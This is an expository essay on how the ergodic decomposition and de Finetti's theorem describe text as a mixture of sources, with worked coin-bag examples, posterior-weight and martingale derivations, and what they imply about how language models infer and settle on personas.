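# Ergodic decomposition and the personas of language models

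## Mixtures of sources and the question about personas

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from sources including novelists, forum users, lawyers, writers of instruction manuals and many machines. The network might learn to distinguish these sources, each with its own statistics and voice, or it might learn a single average of them. Two theorems of probability theory, the ergodic decomposition and de Finetti's theorem, are relevant because they give conditions under which a body of random sequences splits into simpler sources. One can use this split to work out what the best possible predictor would do. Neither theorem is about neural networks, so experiments are needed to find out how close a trained network comes to that predictor.

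### Predicting text and imitating writers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, $w_1 \dots w_n$, it outputs a probability for every candidate next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. During pretraining, developers run the model over a large corpus and adjust its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to lower the loss. The loss is the average of $-\log P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$ over the corpus, where $w_{n+1}$ is the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

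A *base model* is a network that has had only this training. *Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, typically by reinforcing responses that people or other models rate as helpful.

Predicting text well requires some understanding of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model continuing a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to fit what Linda knows, what David wants, and what the story's implicit author intends. A *persona* is a character or speaker, with stable traits, whose text the model can produce. Linda and David are personas, and so is the helpful assistant of a chat product. The *simulated author* is the writer that the continuation implies, who may be quite unlike any of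 the characters, just as a novelist who writes about a murderer need not be one.

This way of thinking about language models developed in 2022 and 2023. In the essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, should be understood as a simulator that can run any number of characters, and that it fits none of the types of AI earlier theorists had debated. The Astral Codex Ten post *janus simulators* dates the essay to September 2022, just before ChatGPT was released.

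A few months later Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote the context. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author, so most articles are coherent even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not, and a model can best predict the rest of an article by inferring from its opening which type wrote it. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles with no author labels. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author type correctly 98% of the time on new articles. Three types with fixed lists of beliefs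 are an easy case, because real writers overlap far more.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. It describes a dialogue agent as holding a distribution over characters, which it refines as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one character in advance. The paper compares this to the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a language model in the same role produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits those answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether the characters are explicitly represented inside the network, so their account only partly answers the question about distinct sources. The vocabulary of mixtures has remained in use, as in the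 title of *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026).

### A coin from a bag

A bag of biased coins illustrates a few terms that the theorems rely on. Someone draws a coin from the bag, flips it for a whole sequence, then puts it back and draws again for the next sequence. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up as a minimal model of data from many sources.

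A random process is *stationary* if its statistics do not depend on position in the sequence. In a stationary sequence of coin flips, the pattern heads, heads, tails has the same probability at flips 1 to 3 as at flips 1,001 to 1,003. A stationary process is *ergodic* if one long enough sample shows all its statistics. Repeated flips of a single coin are ergodic, since counting heads for long enough shows the coin's bias. An ergodic process can also have memory. For example, a generator that never emits two 1s in a row, but otherwise chooses between 0 and 1 at random, is ergodic.

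The bag is stationary but *nonergodic*. Suppose it holds two coins, A, which lands heads 0.8 of the time, and B, which lands heads 0.4 of the time, and each is equally likely to be drawn. Across all sequences, 60% of flips are heads, but the frequency of heads within a long sequence settles at 0.8 in half of the sequences and at 0.4 in the other half. A nonergodic process combines several ergodic processes, one of which is chosen at the start of each sequence and generates the whole sequence. Each one is called a *component* of the mixture, or a source, and its *prior weight* is the share of training sequences that come from it.

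Riechers and colleagues argue that text from the internet is nonergodic in this way. Their example is the word "Mr.", which in some books precedes "Dursley" and in others "Wonka". A reader who opens one of these books at random cannot know which name to expect, but after seeing it once has little doubt about the next time. Readers work out a text's language, genre, author and attitude in the same way, roughly from coarse to fine. Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research group Simplex, use the opening "Do not make", which could begin a Reddit comment or a line in an instruction manual. The source was fixed before the first word, and each further word gives the reader more evidence about which source it is.

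### The two theorems

The bag is nonergodic because somebody assembled it from parts. By the *ergodic decomposition* theorem, every stationary process has a description of this kind, whether or not anybody assembled it. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,d\mu(\theta),$$

where each $P_\theta$ is a stationary ergodic process and $\mu$ gives the prior weights. For the bag, the integral is just a sum of two terms.

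The lecture notes *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* construct the components from long-run frequencies. The long-run frequencies of all finite patterns in one infinite sequence together define a process, which is stationary and ergodic. Two sequences belong to the same component if all their frequencies agree, and the weight of a component is the probability that the original process produces a sequence belonging to it. The decomposition is unique because an ergodic process is never a mixture of other stationary processes. For any two different components, there is a set of infinite sequences that has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. So if there are countably many components, an observer who keeps reading will, with probability 1, identify the component that produced the sequence, though the theorem puts no bound on how long that takes.

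Apart from stationarity, the theorem requires only a technical condition on the space of outcomes, which sequences over a finite vocabulary satisfy. Stationarity fits documents poorly because they have beginnings and ends. *The ergodic decomposition of asymptotically mean stationary random sources* (2008) extends the result to a wider class of sources, whose statistics may vary with position as long as their averages over longer and longer stretches converge.

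A component is a set of statistics, and nothing guarantees that the components of web text correspond to authors, let alone characters. For example, two clerks who fill in the same form in the same way belong to one component, and a columnist who also posts furious comments under another name may well belong to two. The existence of a decomposition is also no evidence that a corpus has many components, since an ergodic process satisfies the theorem with only one.

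*De Finetti's theorem* assumes more and yields more. A sequence is *exchangeable* if its probability does not change when its items are reordered. Every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent draws:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid\theta)\;p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the hidden source, such as the bias of the coin, and $p(\theta)$ for its prior weight. An infinite exchangeable sequence is also stationary, so this is the special case of the ergodic decomposition in which the draws within each component are independent. The representation can fail for finite sequences. For example, two flips that always come out opposite, with either order equally likely, are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But they can't be a mixture of independent flips of a single coin, because any such mixture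 sometimes produces two heads or two tails.

Text is not exchangeable. As Ray and colleagues point out, "I kid you not" loses its meaning when its words are shuffled. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, accept that word order matters for syntax but argue that a document's topic depends little on it, so exchangeability is a reasonable starting assumption for topics. This seems right, since a shuffled article about hurricanes is still recognisably about hurricanes, but shuffling also removes much of what distinguishes one writer from another.

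*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) extends de Finetti's theorem to sequences in which order matters. A Markov chain is a process in which the next item depends only on the current one. The paper proves that a recurrent process, meaning one that keeps returning to its starting state, is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is *partially exchangeable*. In a partially exchangeable process, two sequences have the same probability whenever they start in the same state and contain the same transitions equally often. For example, HHTHT and HTHHT must be equally likely, since both start with heads and contain one HH, two HTs and one TH. HHHTT has just as many heads but different transitions, so a mixture of Markov chains can give it a different probability. Under full exchangeability, all three would have to be equally likely.

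A Markov chain over single words is still a crude model of prose, where a word can depend on something written pages earlier. The ergodic decomposition allows components with memory of any length, so it is the more relevant of the two theorems for language.

### Two coins, three flips

Suppose the bag holds A and B as before, with prior weights of one half each, and the first three flips are heads, heads, tails. This sequence has probability $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ under coin A and $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.096$ under coin B. The *posterior weight* of a component is the probability that it is the active one given the text so far. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior weight of A is $0.128/(0.128+0.096) = 0.128/0.224 = 0.57$. The best prediction for the probability of heads on the next flip is the average of the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by their posterior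 weights, $0.57 \times 0.8 + 0.43 \times 0.4 = 0.63$.

| Flips so far | Posterior weight of A | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HH | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| HHT | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The ideal predictor's 0.63 probability of heads matches neither coin. With so little evidence, the predictor blends the two coins' probabilities instead of imitating one coin, and the blend changes with every flip.

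Each head doubles the odds on A, and each tail divides them by three. The *evidence rate* is the average log-likelihood ratio per token by which text from one source favours that source over a rival. When A is the active coin, the rate is $0.8 \ln 2 - 0.2 \ln 3 \approx 0.33$ nats per flip (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). At this rate, three flips provide little evidence, but thirty are enough to be decisive. With 24 heads in 30 flips, the odds on A are $2^{24}/3^{6}$, or about 23,000 to 1, and the blend predicts almost exactly as coin A would.

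*In-context inference* is working out the source from the text in the prompt, with no change to the network's weights. Riechers and colleagues argue that any network that predicts well should do this, because the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones at every position. A network that has reached the minimum on sequences from this bag must therefore output 0.63 after heads, heads, tails.

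This determines what the network should output, but not how it computes it. A network could arrive at 0.63 by keeping a running tally of heads and tails, without representing coin A internally. When the sources have changing hidden states, token counts are generally not enough, and an ideal predictor needs a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the data's generator, given the text so far. Ray and colleagues have worked out the geometry that such beliefs should have inside a network, so the network's internal mechanism can be tested as well as its output.

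### Three predictions about personas

If language models predict a mixture almost ideally, and if personas behave like its components, the theory has consequences for how personas are selected, how stable a character is, and how models infer the writer.

A prompt should select a persona the way a series of flips selects a coin. Each persona's prior weight is multiplied by how well that persona fits the text. When the prompt is ambiguous, common personas should dominate, and a rare one should appear only given strong evidence. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to post-training, which on their view elicits and refines a character that the base model could already produce. This view would be hard to reconcile with an assistant whose behavior had no counterpart in the pretraining text.

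A persona should also become more stable as a conversation gets longer. The source in a nonergodic process never changes partway through a sequence, so the posterior weight of the active persona should approach 1, and a stray remark that would have changed which persona was most probable at the start should have little effect after fifty pages. If the persona drifts even though nothing in the text favours another, then either the network predicts the mixture poorly or written text is not the kind of mixture the theorem describes.

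Finally, a model should estimate who wrote any text it is given, whether that is an essay, a story or the user's messages, even if no one asks it to. How quickly the estimate sharpens should depend on the evidence rate. Two writers with nearly the same habits should be hard to tell apart for a long time, though a peculiar turn of phrase may identify a writer within a sentence.

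## What an ideal predictor of a mixture keeps track of

The best prediction rule for the two coins in the bag is also best for any mixture, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### Posterior weights

Suppose a corpus contains text from several sources, numbered $i = 1, 2, \dots$, with prior weights $\pi_i$ that add up to 1. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $P_i(x_{1:n})$ for the probability that source $i$ produces them. A random sequence from the corpus begins with these tokens with probability

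$$P(x_{1:n})=\sum_i \pi_i\,P_i(x_{1:n}).$$

The probability of the next token is $P(x_{1:n+1})$ divided by $P(x_{1:n})$. Within each source, $P_i(x_{1:n+1}) = P_i(x_{1:n})\,P_i(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, and substituting this into the sum gives

$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_i \rho_i(n)\,P_i(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}),\qquad \rho_i(n)=\frac{\pi_i\,P_i(x_{1:n})}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P_j(x_{1:n})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $\rho_i(n)$ is the posterior weight of source $i$ after $n$ tokens. So the best prediction is an average of the sources' own predictions under the posterior weights. There is no need to recompute the weights from scratch when a new token arrives, because

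$$\rho_i(n+1)=\rho_i(n)\,\frac{P_i(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})}{P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})}.$$

A source gains weight if it gave the new token a higher probability than the mixture as a whole did, loses weight if it gave a lower one, and keeps the same weight if the two probabilities were equal.

Ray and colleagues point out that the numerator of this rule involves source $i$ alone. The other sources enter only through the denominator, which is the same for every source and so cancels when one compares two of them. Adding a million legal contracts to the corpus would shrink every novelist's prior weight but leave the odds between any two novelists unchanged.

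### Sources with hidden states

A coin's probability of heads never changes, so an observer of the bag only has to track the weights. Most sources also have some internal state. A recipe, for instance, moves from a list of ingredients to a list of steps, so a reader who is sure the text is a recipe still has to work out which part it has reached.

The standard model of such a source is a hidden Markov model. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state (or stays put). One matrix per token, $T^{(x)}$, describes its behaviour: the entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that a generator in state $s$ emits $x$ and moves to $s'$. Let the row vector $b$ hold an observer's probabilities for the hidden states, which is the belief state. After token $x$ it becomes

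$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the denominator is the probability that the observer gave to $x$.

Ray and colleagues build a mixture by pooling the hidden states of all the sources into one large model and placing the sources' matrices along the diagonal. With two sources, this gives

$$T^{(x)}=\begin{pmatrix}T_1^{(x)} & 0\\ 0 & T_2^{(x)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

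The zeros mean that the generator can never cross from one source to the other. An observer starts with the belief $(\pi_1 b_1,\ \pi_2 b_2)$, where $b_i$ is the initial belief about the state of source $i$. Multiplying by the matrix acts on each block separately, and the normalisation then divides both blocks by the same number. So the belief keeps its form at every later position:

$$b=(\rho_1 b_1,\ \rho_2 b_2).$$

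Here $b_i$ is the belief about the hidden state of source $i$, assuming source $i$ is the active one. It evolves as it would if source $i$ were the only source. The weight $\rho_i$ follows the update rule for posterior weights, with $b_i T_i^{(x)}\mathbf 1$ as the probability of the token under source $i$.

Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, gives an example that shows why an observer needs both parts. One generator never emits two 0s in a row, the other never emits two 1s in a row, and each emits 0 or 1 with equal probability whenever its rule allows both. With equal priors, the two generators are equally probable after the tokens 0, 1 and also after 1, 0. After 0, 1, the generator that forbids double 1s cannot emit another 1, and the other does so half the time, so the next token is 1 with probability 1/4. After 1, 0, the generator that forbids double 0s has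 to emit a 1, and the other does so half the time, so the probability is 3/4. The predictions differ because the observer's beliefs about the state of each generator differ, even though the token counts and posterior weights are the same.

The product form also has a simple geometry. With two sources of three hidden states each, the belief consists of six probabilities. The three that belong to source 1 add up to $\rho_1$, so they lie on a triangle whose size is proportional to $\rho_1$. A belief of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ within source 1 appears at $(0.45, 0.27, 0.18)$ when the source has weight 0.9, and at $(0.05, 0.03, 0.02)$ when it has weight 0.1. Stacking the triangles for all weights from 0 to 1 gives a cone with its tip at zero. As evidence for source 1 accumulates, the belief moves toward the wide end of source 1's cone and toward the tip of source 2's. Distinctions within source 2 shrink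 toward zero, as they should, since they now have almost no effect on the prediction. Ray and colleagues call this telescoping, and they recovered the two cones from the activations of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

Predicting a mixture can take far more memory than predicting any of its parts. The last token is enough to predict the next one from either of Crutchfield's two generators, but no fixed number of recent tokens is enough for their mixture. While the sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the odds between the generators keep swinging between even and two to one, whereas a 0, 0 even a thousand tokens earlier would have identified the generator.

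In his other example, one source emits only 1s and the other is a fair coin, so neither has any memory. With equal priors, the posterior weight of the fair coin after $k$ ones in a row is $1/(1+2^k)$, which gives 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. Each additional 1 produces a new posterior with a different prediction, so an ideal predictor needs infinitely many states for a mixture of two sources that have one state each.

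### How fast the weights settle

Taking logarithms of the posterior weights turns the products into sums. For an active source $i$ and a rival $j$,

$$\ln\frac{\rho_i(n)}{\rho_j(n)}=\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P_i(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_j(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}.$$

The prior enters the log-odds once, and every token then adds evidence. Over a long text, the average evidence per token approaches the evidence rate $r$, so the log-odds grow by about $r$ nats per token. If a source has a prior weight of one in a million and a single rival has nearly all the rest, the source's log-odds start at $-\ln 10^6$, or $-13.8$ nats. If text from the source favours it by 0.1 nats per token, the odds become even after 138 tokens, about a paragraph. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes another 4.6 nats, or 46 tokens.

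| Evidence rate (nats per token) | Tokens until a one-in-a-million source draws level | Tokens until it has 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 138 | 184 |
| 0.01 | 1,382 | 1,841 |
| 0.001 | 13,816 | 18,411 |

These are averages, and individual texts vary around them. With coin A from the bag, the log-odds after 30 flips average 10.0 nats with a standard deviation of 3.9, so an unlucky run can leave the observer much less certain than usual. But the average evidence grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

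The evidence rate also depends on which of two sources is active. In the mixture of constant 1s and a fair coin, each 1 from the constant source adds only $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats in its favour. If the fair coin is active, the first 0 rules out the constant source, and on average it comes on the second flip. Riechers and colleagues distinguish several ways in which sources can differ. Some have different vocabularies, so that one word is decisive, as "Wonka" is. Others share a vocabulary but forbid different sequences. A third kind allow the same sequences and differ only in how often they produce them, so a predictor never entirely rules out the wrong source.

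Slow identification turns out to be cheap. The mixture probability $P(x_{1:n})$ is a sum that includes the term $\pi_i P_i(x_{1:n})$, so it is at least as large as that term. Taking negative logarithms,

$$-\ln P(x_{1:n})\ \le\ -\ln P_i(x_{1:n})+\ln\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

The left side is the total loss of the ideal predictor, and the first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that was given the source's identity from the start. So when the source has a prior weight of one in a million, not knowing its identity adds at most 13.8 nats to the total loss, however long the document is. Crutchfield bounds the average over all sources by the entropy of the prior weights, which is 0.69 nats for two equally likely coins. If two writers are so similar that telling them apart takes 10,000 tokens, mistaking one for the other barely affects the predictions until then.

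### A few sources or a continuum

With a finite number of sources, the posterior weights of the wrong ones shrink exponentially, and so does the excess loss per token (the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows which source is active). Riechers and colleagues calculated this for bags of coins with evenly spaced biases. Oddly, the loss in their curves rises at first. Suppose the bag holds three coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the active coin is the fair one. Before the first flip, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5, which happens to be right. After one head it gives 0.58, because the head makes the third coin more likely. Its expected loss rises from 0.693 to 0.707 nats, and falls only as further flips correct the prediction.

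The picture changes if the bag contains a coin for every possible bias. The predictor then has to estimate a number rather than choose from a list. After $L$ flips, the observed frequency of heads misses the true bias $p$ by some amount $\delta$, whose mean square is $p(1-p)/L$. Predicting with $p+\delta$ instead of $p$ costs about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$ nats per flip. Multiplying the two, $p$ cancels and the expected excess is

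$$\frac{1}{2L}\ \text{nats per token},$$

which agrees with the limit that Riechers and colleagues derive exactly. It is 0.005 nats after 100 flips and 0.0025 after 200. Since $1/(2L)$ falls so slowly, the total excess over the sequence has no upper bound and grows like $\tfrac12\ln L$.

Real writers would vary in more than one respect. *Signatures of Infinity* (Crutchfield and Marzen, 2015) considers sources that differ in $K$ continuous parameters and shows that the information the past shares with the future grows with length $L$ as $(K/2)\ln L$. If each source alone has only a finite amount of this information, the growth comes entirely from the need to remember which source is active. The logarithmic growth implies an excess loss of about $K/(2L)$ nats per token, so if writers differed along 20 independent dimensions, a predictor would still lose about 0.01 nats per token after 1,000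 tokens. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby) had derived the logarithm earlier, as one of three possible behaviours. The shared information can also stay finite or grow as a power of $L$, and the paper associates power-law growth with models that have infinitely many parameters.

In a continuum of sources, no single source ever reaches a weight of 1. The range of plausible sources narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the length of the text. For a roughly fair coin, the standard deviation of the estimated probability of heads is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000. The weights of a few well-separated sources stabilize much faster as the text gets longer. After 1,000 tokens, one untypical token has a negligible effect on those weights, but it moves an estimate in a continuum by about one part in a thousand. A persona that is a point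 on a continuous scale should therefore be easier to shift than one of a handful of distinct characters, even for an ideal predictor.

We can't easily tell from a curve of loss against position which case applies to text. Riechers and colleagues note that nested grammatical structure can produce a power-law decline in loss even when there is only one source. Crutchfield and Marzen also cite evidence that the shared information in natural language grows roughly as the square root of the length. That is faster than $(K/2)\ln L$ for any fixed $K$, so a continuum with a fixed number of parameters is probably too simple a model as well.

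### What low loss implies about a network

Three claims about a network that has learned a mixture well are easily confused. The weakest is that the network predicts as if it held posterior weights. A stronger claim is that its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, encode those weights. The strongest is that it has separate machinery for each source. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next.

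A network with optimal loss must predict as if it held the weights, as in the two-coin example. In practice, networks only come close to the minimum, and a near-minimal loss barely constrains their predictions on rare sources. Suppose a network ignored a one-in-a-million source, and its loss on that source's text rose by 1 nat per token as a result. Its average loss would rise by a millionth of a nat per token, too little to notice. Riechers and colleagues point out that the training loss also doesn't constrain the network's behaviour in contexts that never occur in training.

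Whether the activations have to encode the weights depends on the architecture. In the example of coins with biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, a predictor that is certain of the fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does one that has excluded the fair coin and is evenly split between the other two. If the next flip is heads, the first should stay at 0.5 and the second should move to 0.625, so the next-token probabilities alone aren't enough to update the prediction. A recurrent network passes a single summary of the past from each token to the next, and that summary has to contain the weights in some form if the network is to predict optimally however long the sequence runs. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step, so it can work out the weights when it needs them and doesn't have to encode them at every step.

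*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal next-token predictor need not form a belief state. A vector is a belief state for a prefix if some procedure can use that vector alone to sample the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. The counterexample has only two sequences, ACA and BCB, each with probability one half, which we can treat as a mixture of two sources. The first letter identifies the source, but the next letter is C in both cases, so the network can feed the same vector into its output layer after A as after B. At the next step it looks back at the first letter, produces different vectors for AC and BC, and predicts the last letter correctly. Its loss is optimal throughout, even though the vector after the first letter contains no information about the source, whose posterior weight is already 0 or 1.

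Training a network to predict several future tokens at once doesn't guarantee that it forms a belief state if it predicts each token separately. A counterexample uses four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which D means that the next two letters are the same and S means that they differ. After either D or S, each of the two remaining letters is A or B with equal probability. A network that predicts each position separately can therefore represent D and S identically at that point, although they imply different pairs of letters. Hu and colleagues propose a network that also reads the text backwards from the end and learns to predict the token just before any given ending. They prove that an ideal network of this type forms a belief state.

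The theorem shows only that a predictor without belief states can exist, and training might rarely produce one. Hu and colleagues probed trained networks on a path-finding puzzle and found that the representation of an ordinary next-token predictor contained incomplete information about the rest of the path. But that network had failed to solve the puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about networks that reach the optimum. The theorem also applies only to the vector that enters the output layer. In the example, the letter A is still available elsewhere in the network, because otherwise the network could not make the final prediction.

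Even a network that encodes the weights doesn't have to arrange them in cones. Ray and colleagues state that correct next-token predictions don't require the telescoping geometry. In their example, the beliefs occupy five dimensions and the next-token probabilities only two. They derive the cones by also assuming that updates to the representation are linear up to normalisation and that the network reads its predictions off linearly. Under slightly looser assumptions, a network could store the same information as one full-sized triangle per source, plus a separate record of the weights. Researchers who find cones in a network have therefore learned something about how training works that they could not have deduced from the loss.

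Separate machinery for each source is a further step again, and the continuum of coins shows that it doesn't follow from either of the other claims. If all biases are equally likely in advance, then after $h$ heads in $n$ flips the ideal probability of heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

a rule that goes back to Laplace. Two running counts are enough. They also determine the posterior weight of every coin in the bag, since the weight of bias $p$ is proportional to $p^h(1-p)^{n-h}$. A network that keeps these two counts predicts as if it were weighing infinitely many coins, and its activations encode all the weights, but it contains no part that belongs to any particular coin.

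A language model could treat some differences between writers in the same way. If people vary by degrees in how formal or hostile they are, the model might keep a few running estimates instead of tracking many separate characters. It is harder to see how this shortcut would work for sources with different hidden states and rules, such as a limerick and a tax form. Ray and colleagues leave open what a network should do with a continuum of sources that each have memory.

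### Sources that a network may merge

A network may also treat two sources as one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) works out when a network can do this without making its predictions worse. The theory concerns a finite set of "world states", each of which determines the probabilities of text, and a source can be treated as a world state. An encoding sorts the sources into groups. The predictor receives the group and the context but not the source, so the best it can do is predict the group's average.

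The resulting excess loss equals the average Jensen-Shannon divergence within the groups, a measure of how far the members' next-token distributions lie from their group's average. For example, putting coins A and B into one group means predicting heads with probability 0.6 every time, which adds 0.086 nats of loss per flip. The excess is zero if and only if the members of each group make the same next-token predictions in essentially all training contexts, so the two clerks with identical forms can share a group without adding any loss.

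Zero excess loss does not forbid a network from making needless distinctions, so Dalla Riva also asks which of the loss-free encodings is simplest, in the sense that the group label has the lowest entropy. The answer is the one that merges every pair of sources that the training contexts fail to separate. He then adds an explicit price $\beta$ for each nat of entropy in the label. Splitting a group into two parts, with shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, is worthwhile only if

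$$\mathrm{JS}_\lambda > \beta\,h(\lambda),$$

where $\mathrm{JS}_\lambda$ is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two parts and $h(\lambda)=-\lambda\ln\lambda-(1-\lambda)\ln(1-\lambda)$. For a rare source, both sides are small. Dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the source's average divergence from the rest of the group, in nats per token, has to exceed about $\beta(\ln(1/\lambda)+1)$. This is 5.6$\beta$ for a source with a share of one in a hundred and 14.8$\beta$ for one in a million. So under this kind of pressure, an unusual writer needs a more distinctive style than a common one to avoid being absorbed into the crowd. Dalla Riva does not show that ordinary training imposes such a price, and presents it as a model of a preference for simplicity.

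One of his experiments illustrates that the training contexts matter. He trained small transformers on program code in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and varied the share of the training code that kept its brackets. Nothing in training labelled code as valid or invalid. He then compared the loss on valid code with the loss on the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was practically zero ($-0.002$) when the training code had no brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it kept them, and 0.78 when all of it did.

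The theory applies to mixtures only with some care. Dalla Riva uses "encoding" to mean the distinctions that show up in a model's behaviour, so his theorem is about predictions and does not specify how the activations are organised. His predictor is also given the group label, whereas a language model has to infer the source from the text. Still, the condition for a loss-free merger has a consequence for personas. Suppose two essayists write indistinguishably in the corpus but would disagree about a subject that neither mentions there. A network can merge them without any loss, and its training loss then does nothing to determine which essayist's opinion it will produce when a user raises that subject.

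## What the theory predicts when the model writes the text itself

When a language model writes its own continuation, there is no existing source to infer, as there is when reading someone else's text, but each token it produces becomes part of the text it uses for the next prediction. Cleo Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) distinguishes the network, which only maps a text to probabilities, from the system that repeatedly samples a token and appends it to the text. The system's behavior can be hard to guess from the network, but the mixture theory makes definite predictions about it.

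### Why a run settles on one source

A *martingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Posterior weights are martingales when the next token comes from the ideal predictor's own probabilities. Leaving out the conditioning on earlier tokens, the expected next weight of source $i$ is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\rho_i\,\frac{P_i(x)}{P(x)}=\rho_i\sum_x P_i(x)=\rho_i.$$

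The probability of sampling each token cancels the denominator of the update rule, so sampling leaves the weights unchanged on average. In the two-coin bag, coin A has weight 0.571 after heads, heads, tails. The predictor then produces heads with probability 0.629, which raises the weight to 0.727, or tails with probability 0.371, which lowers it to 0.308. The expected weight after this flip is still 0.571.

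The weights are martingales bounded between 0 and 1, so by Doob's convergence theorem they converge with probability 1. Comparing two ways of continuing a text shows what they converge to. In the first, a program samples each token from the blend of all the sources. In the second, it draws a single source according to the current posterior weights and lets that source write the rest. Both procedures produce every continuation with the same probability. In the second, an observer who sees only the text eventually identifies the source (given countably many different ergodic sources), so in the first the weights must also tend to 0 or 1. The expected final value of a weight is therefore its probability of ending at 1. Since a weight's expected value never changes, a run settles on source $i$ with probability equal to that source's starting weight.

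*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) uses the same equivalence between generating forward from a model and drawing the hidden source from the posterior, for exchangeable data. Statisticians call the procedure predictive resampling, and *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces the argument back to Doob's work of 1949. The argument also covers a continuum of sources. If the bag holds a coin for every bias, all equally likely, one sequence the model writes might settle at 31% heads and the next at 87%, and over many runs every frequency is equally common. A writer's degree of formality could settle in the same way, and the first few sentences would largely determine the level.

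*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines a stricter property, in which the predictions are also martingales, meaning that the probability of an outcome several steps ahead equals its probability at the next step. This holds for exchangeable data but not for prose, where a noun is more likely after "the" than it was one word earlier. The posterior weights are martingales even when the data are not exchangeable.

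A run that has settled also tends to stay settled. A nonnegative martingale that starts at $w$ has a chance of at most $w/c$ of ever reaching a higher level $c$. If one persona has a weight of 0.99, the others have a combined weight of 0.01, and the chance that this combined weight ever reaches one half is at most 2%, however long the run.

None of this shows that the sources are characters. Nardo points out that a model's distribution over continuations can be split in many ways. A model's predictions for a hundred coin tosses might be a mixture of one fair and two biased coins, but we can also describe them as a single odd process, or as a mixture with a separate source for every possible sequence. The weights are martingales in each description. The ergodic decomposition is unique only for stationary processes that run forever, so for a finite story the description is partly a matter of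 choice.

### Two runs from one prompt

Two runs of a short simulation show the settling. Both start from the prompt heads, heads, tails. The first takes its random numbers from successive pairs of decimal digits of π, read as percentages, and the second takes them from Euler's number (2.718...) in the same way. Each flip is heads if the next number is below the predictor's current probability of heads.

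| Run | Twenty sampled flips | Weight of A at the start | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | HHTHH TTHHH HHHHH HHTHH | 0.571 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Euler's number | TTTTT THTHH HTTHT THTTT | 0.571 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The first run contains 80% heads and looks like coin A's output throughout, although two tails in a row briefly lowered A's weight to 0.44. The second run settled on coin B almost at once. Both runs used the same prompt and predictor. Over many runs, 57% would settle on A and 43% on B.

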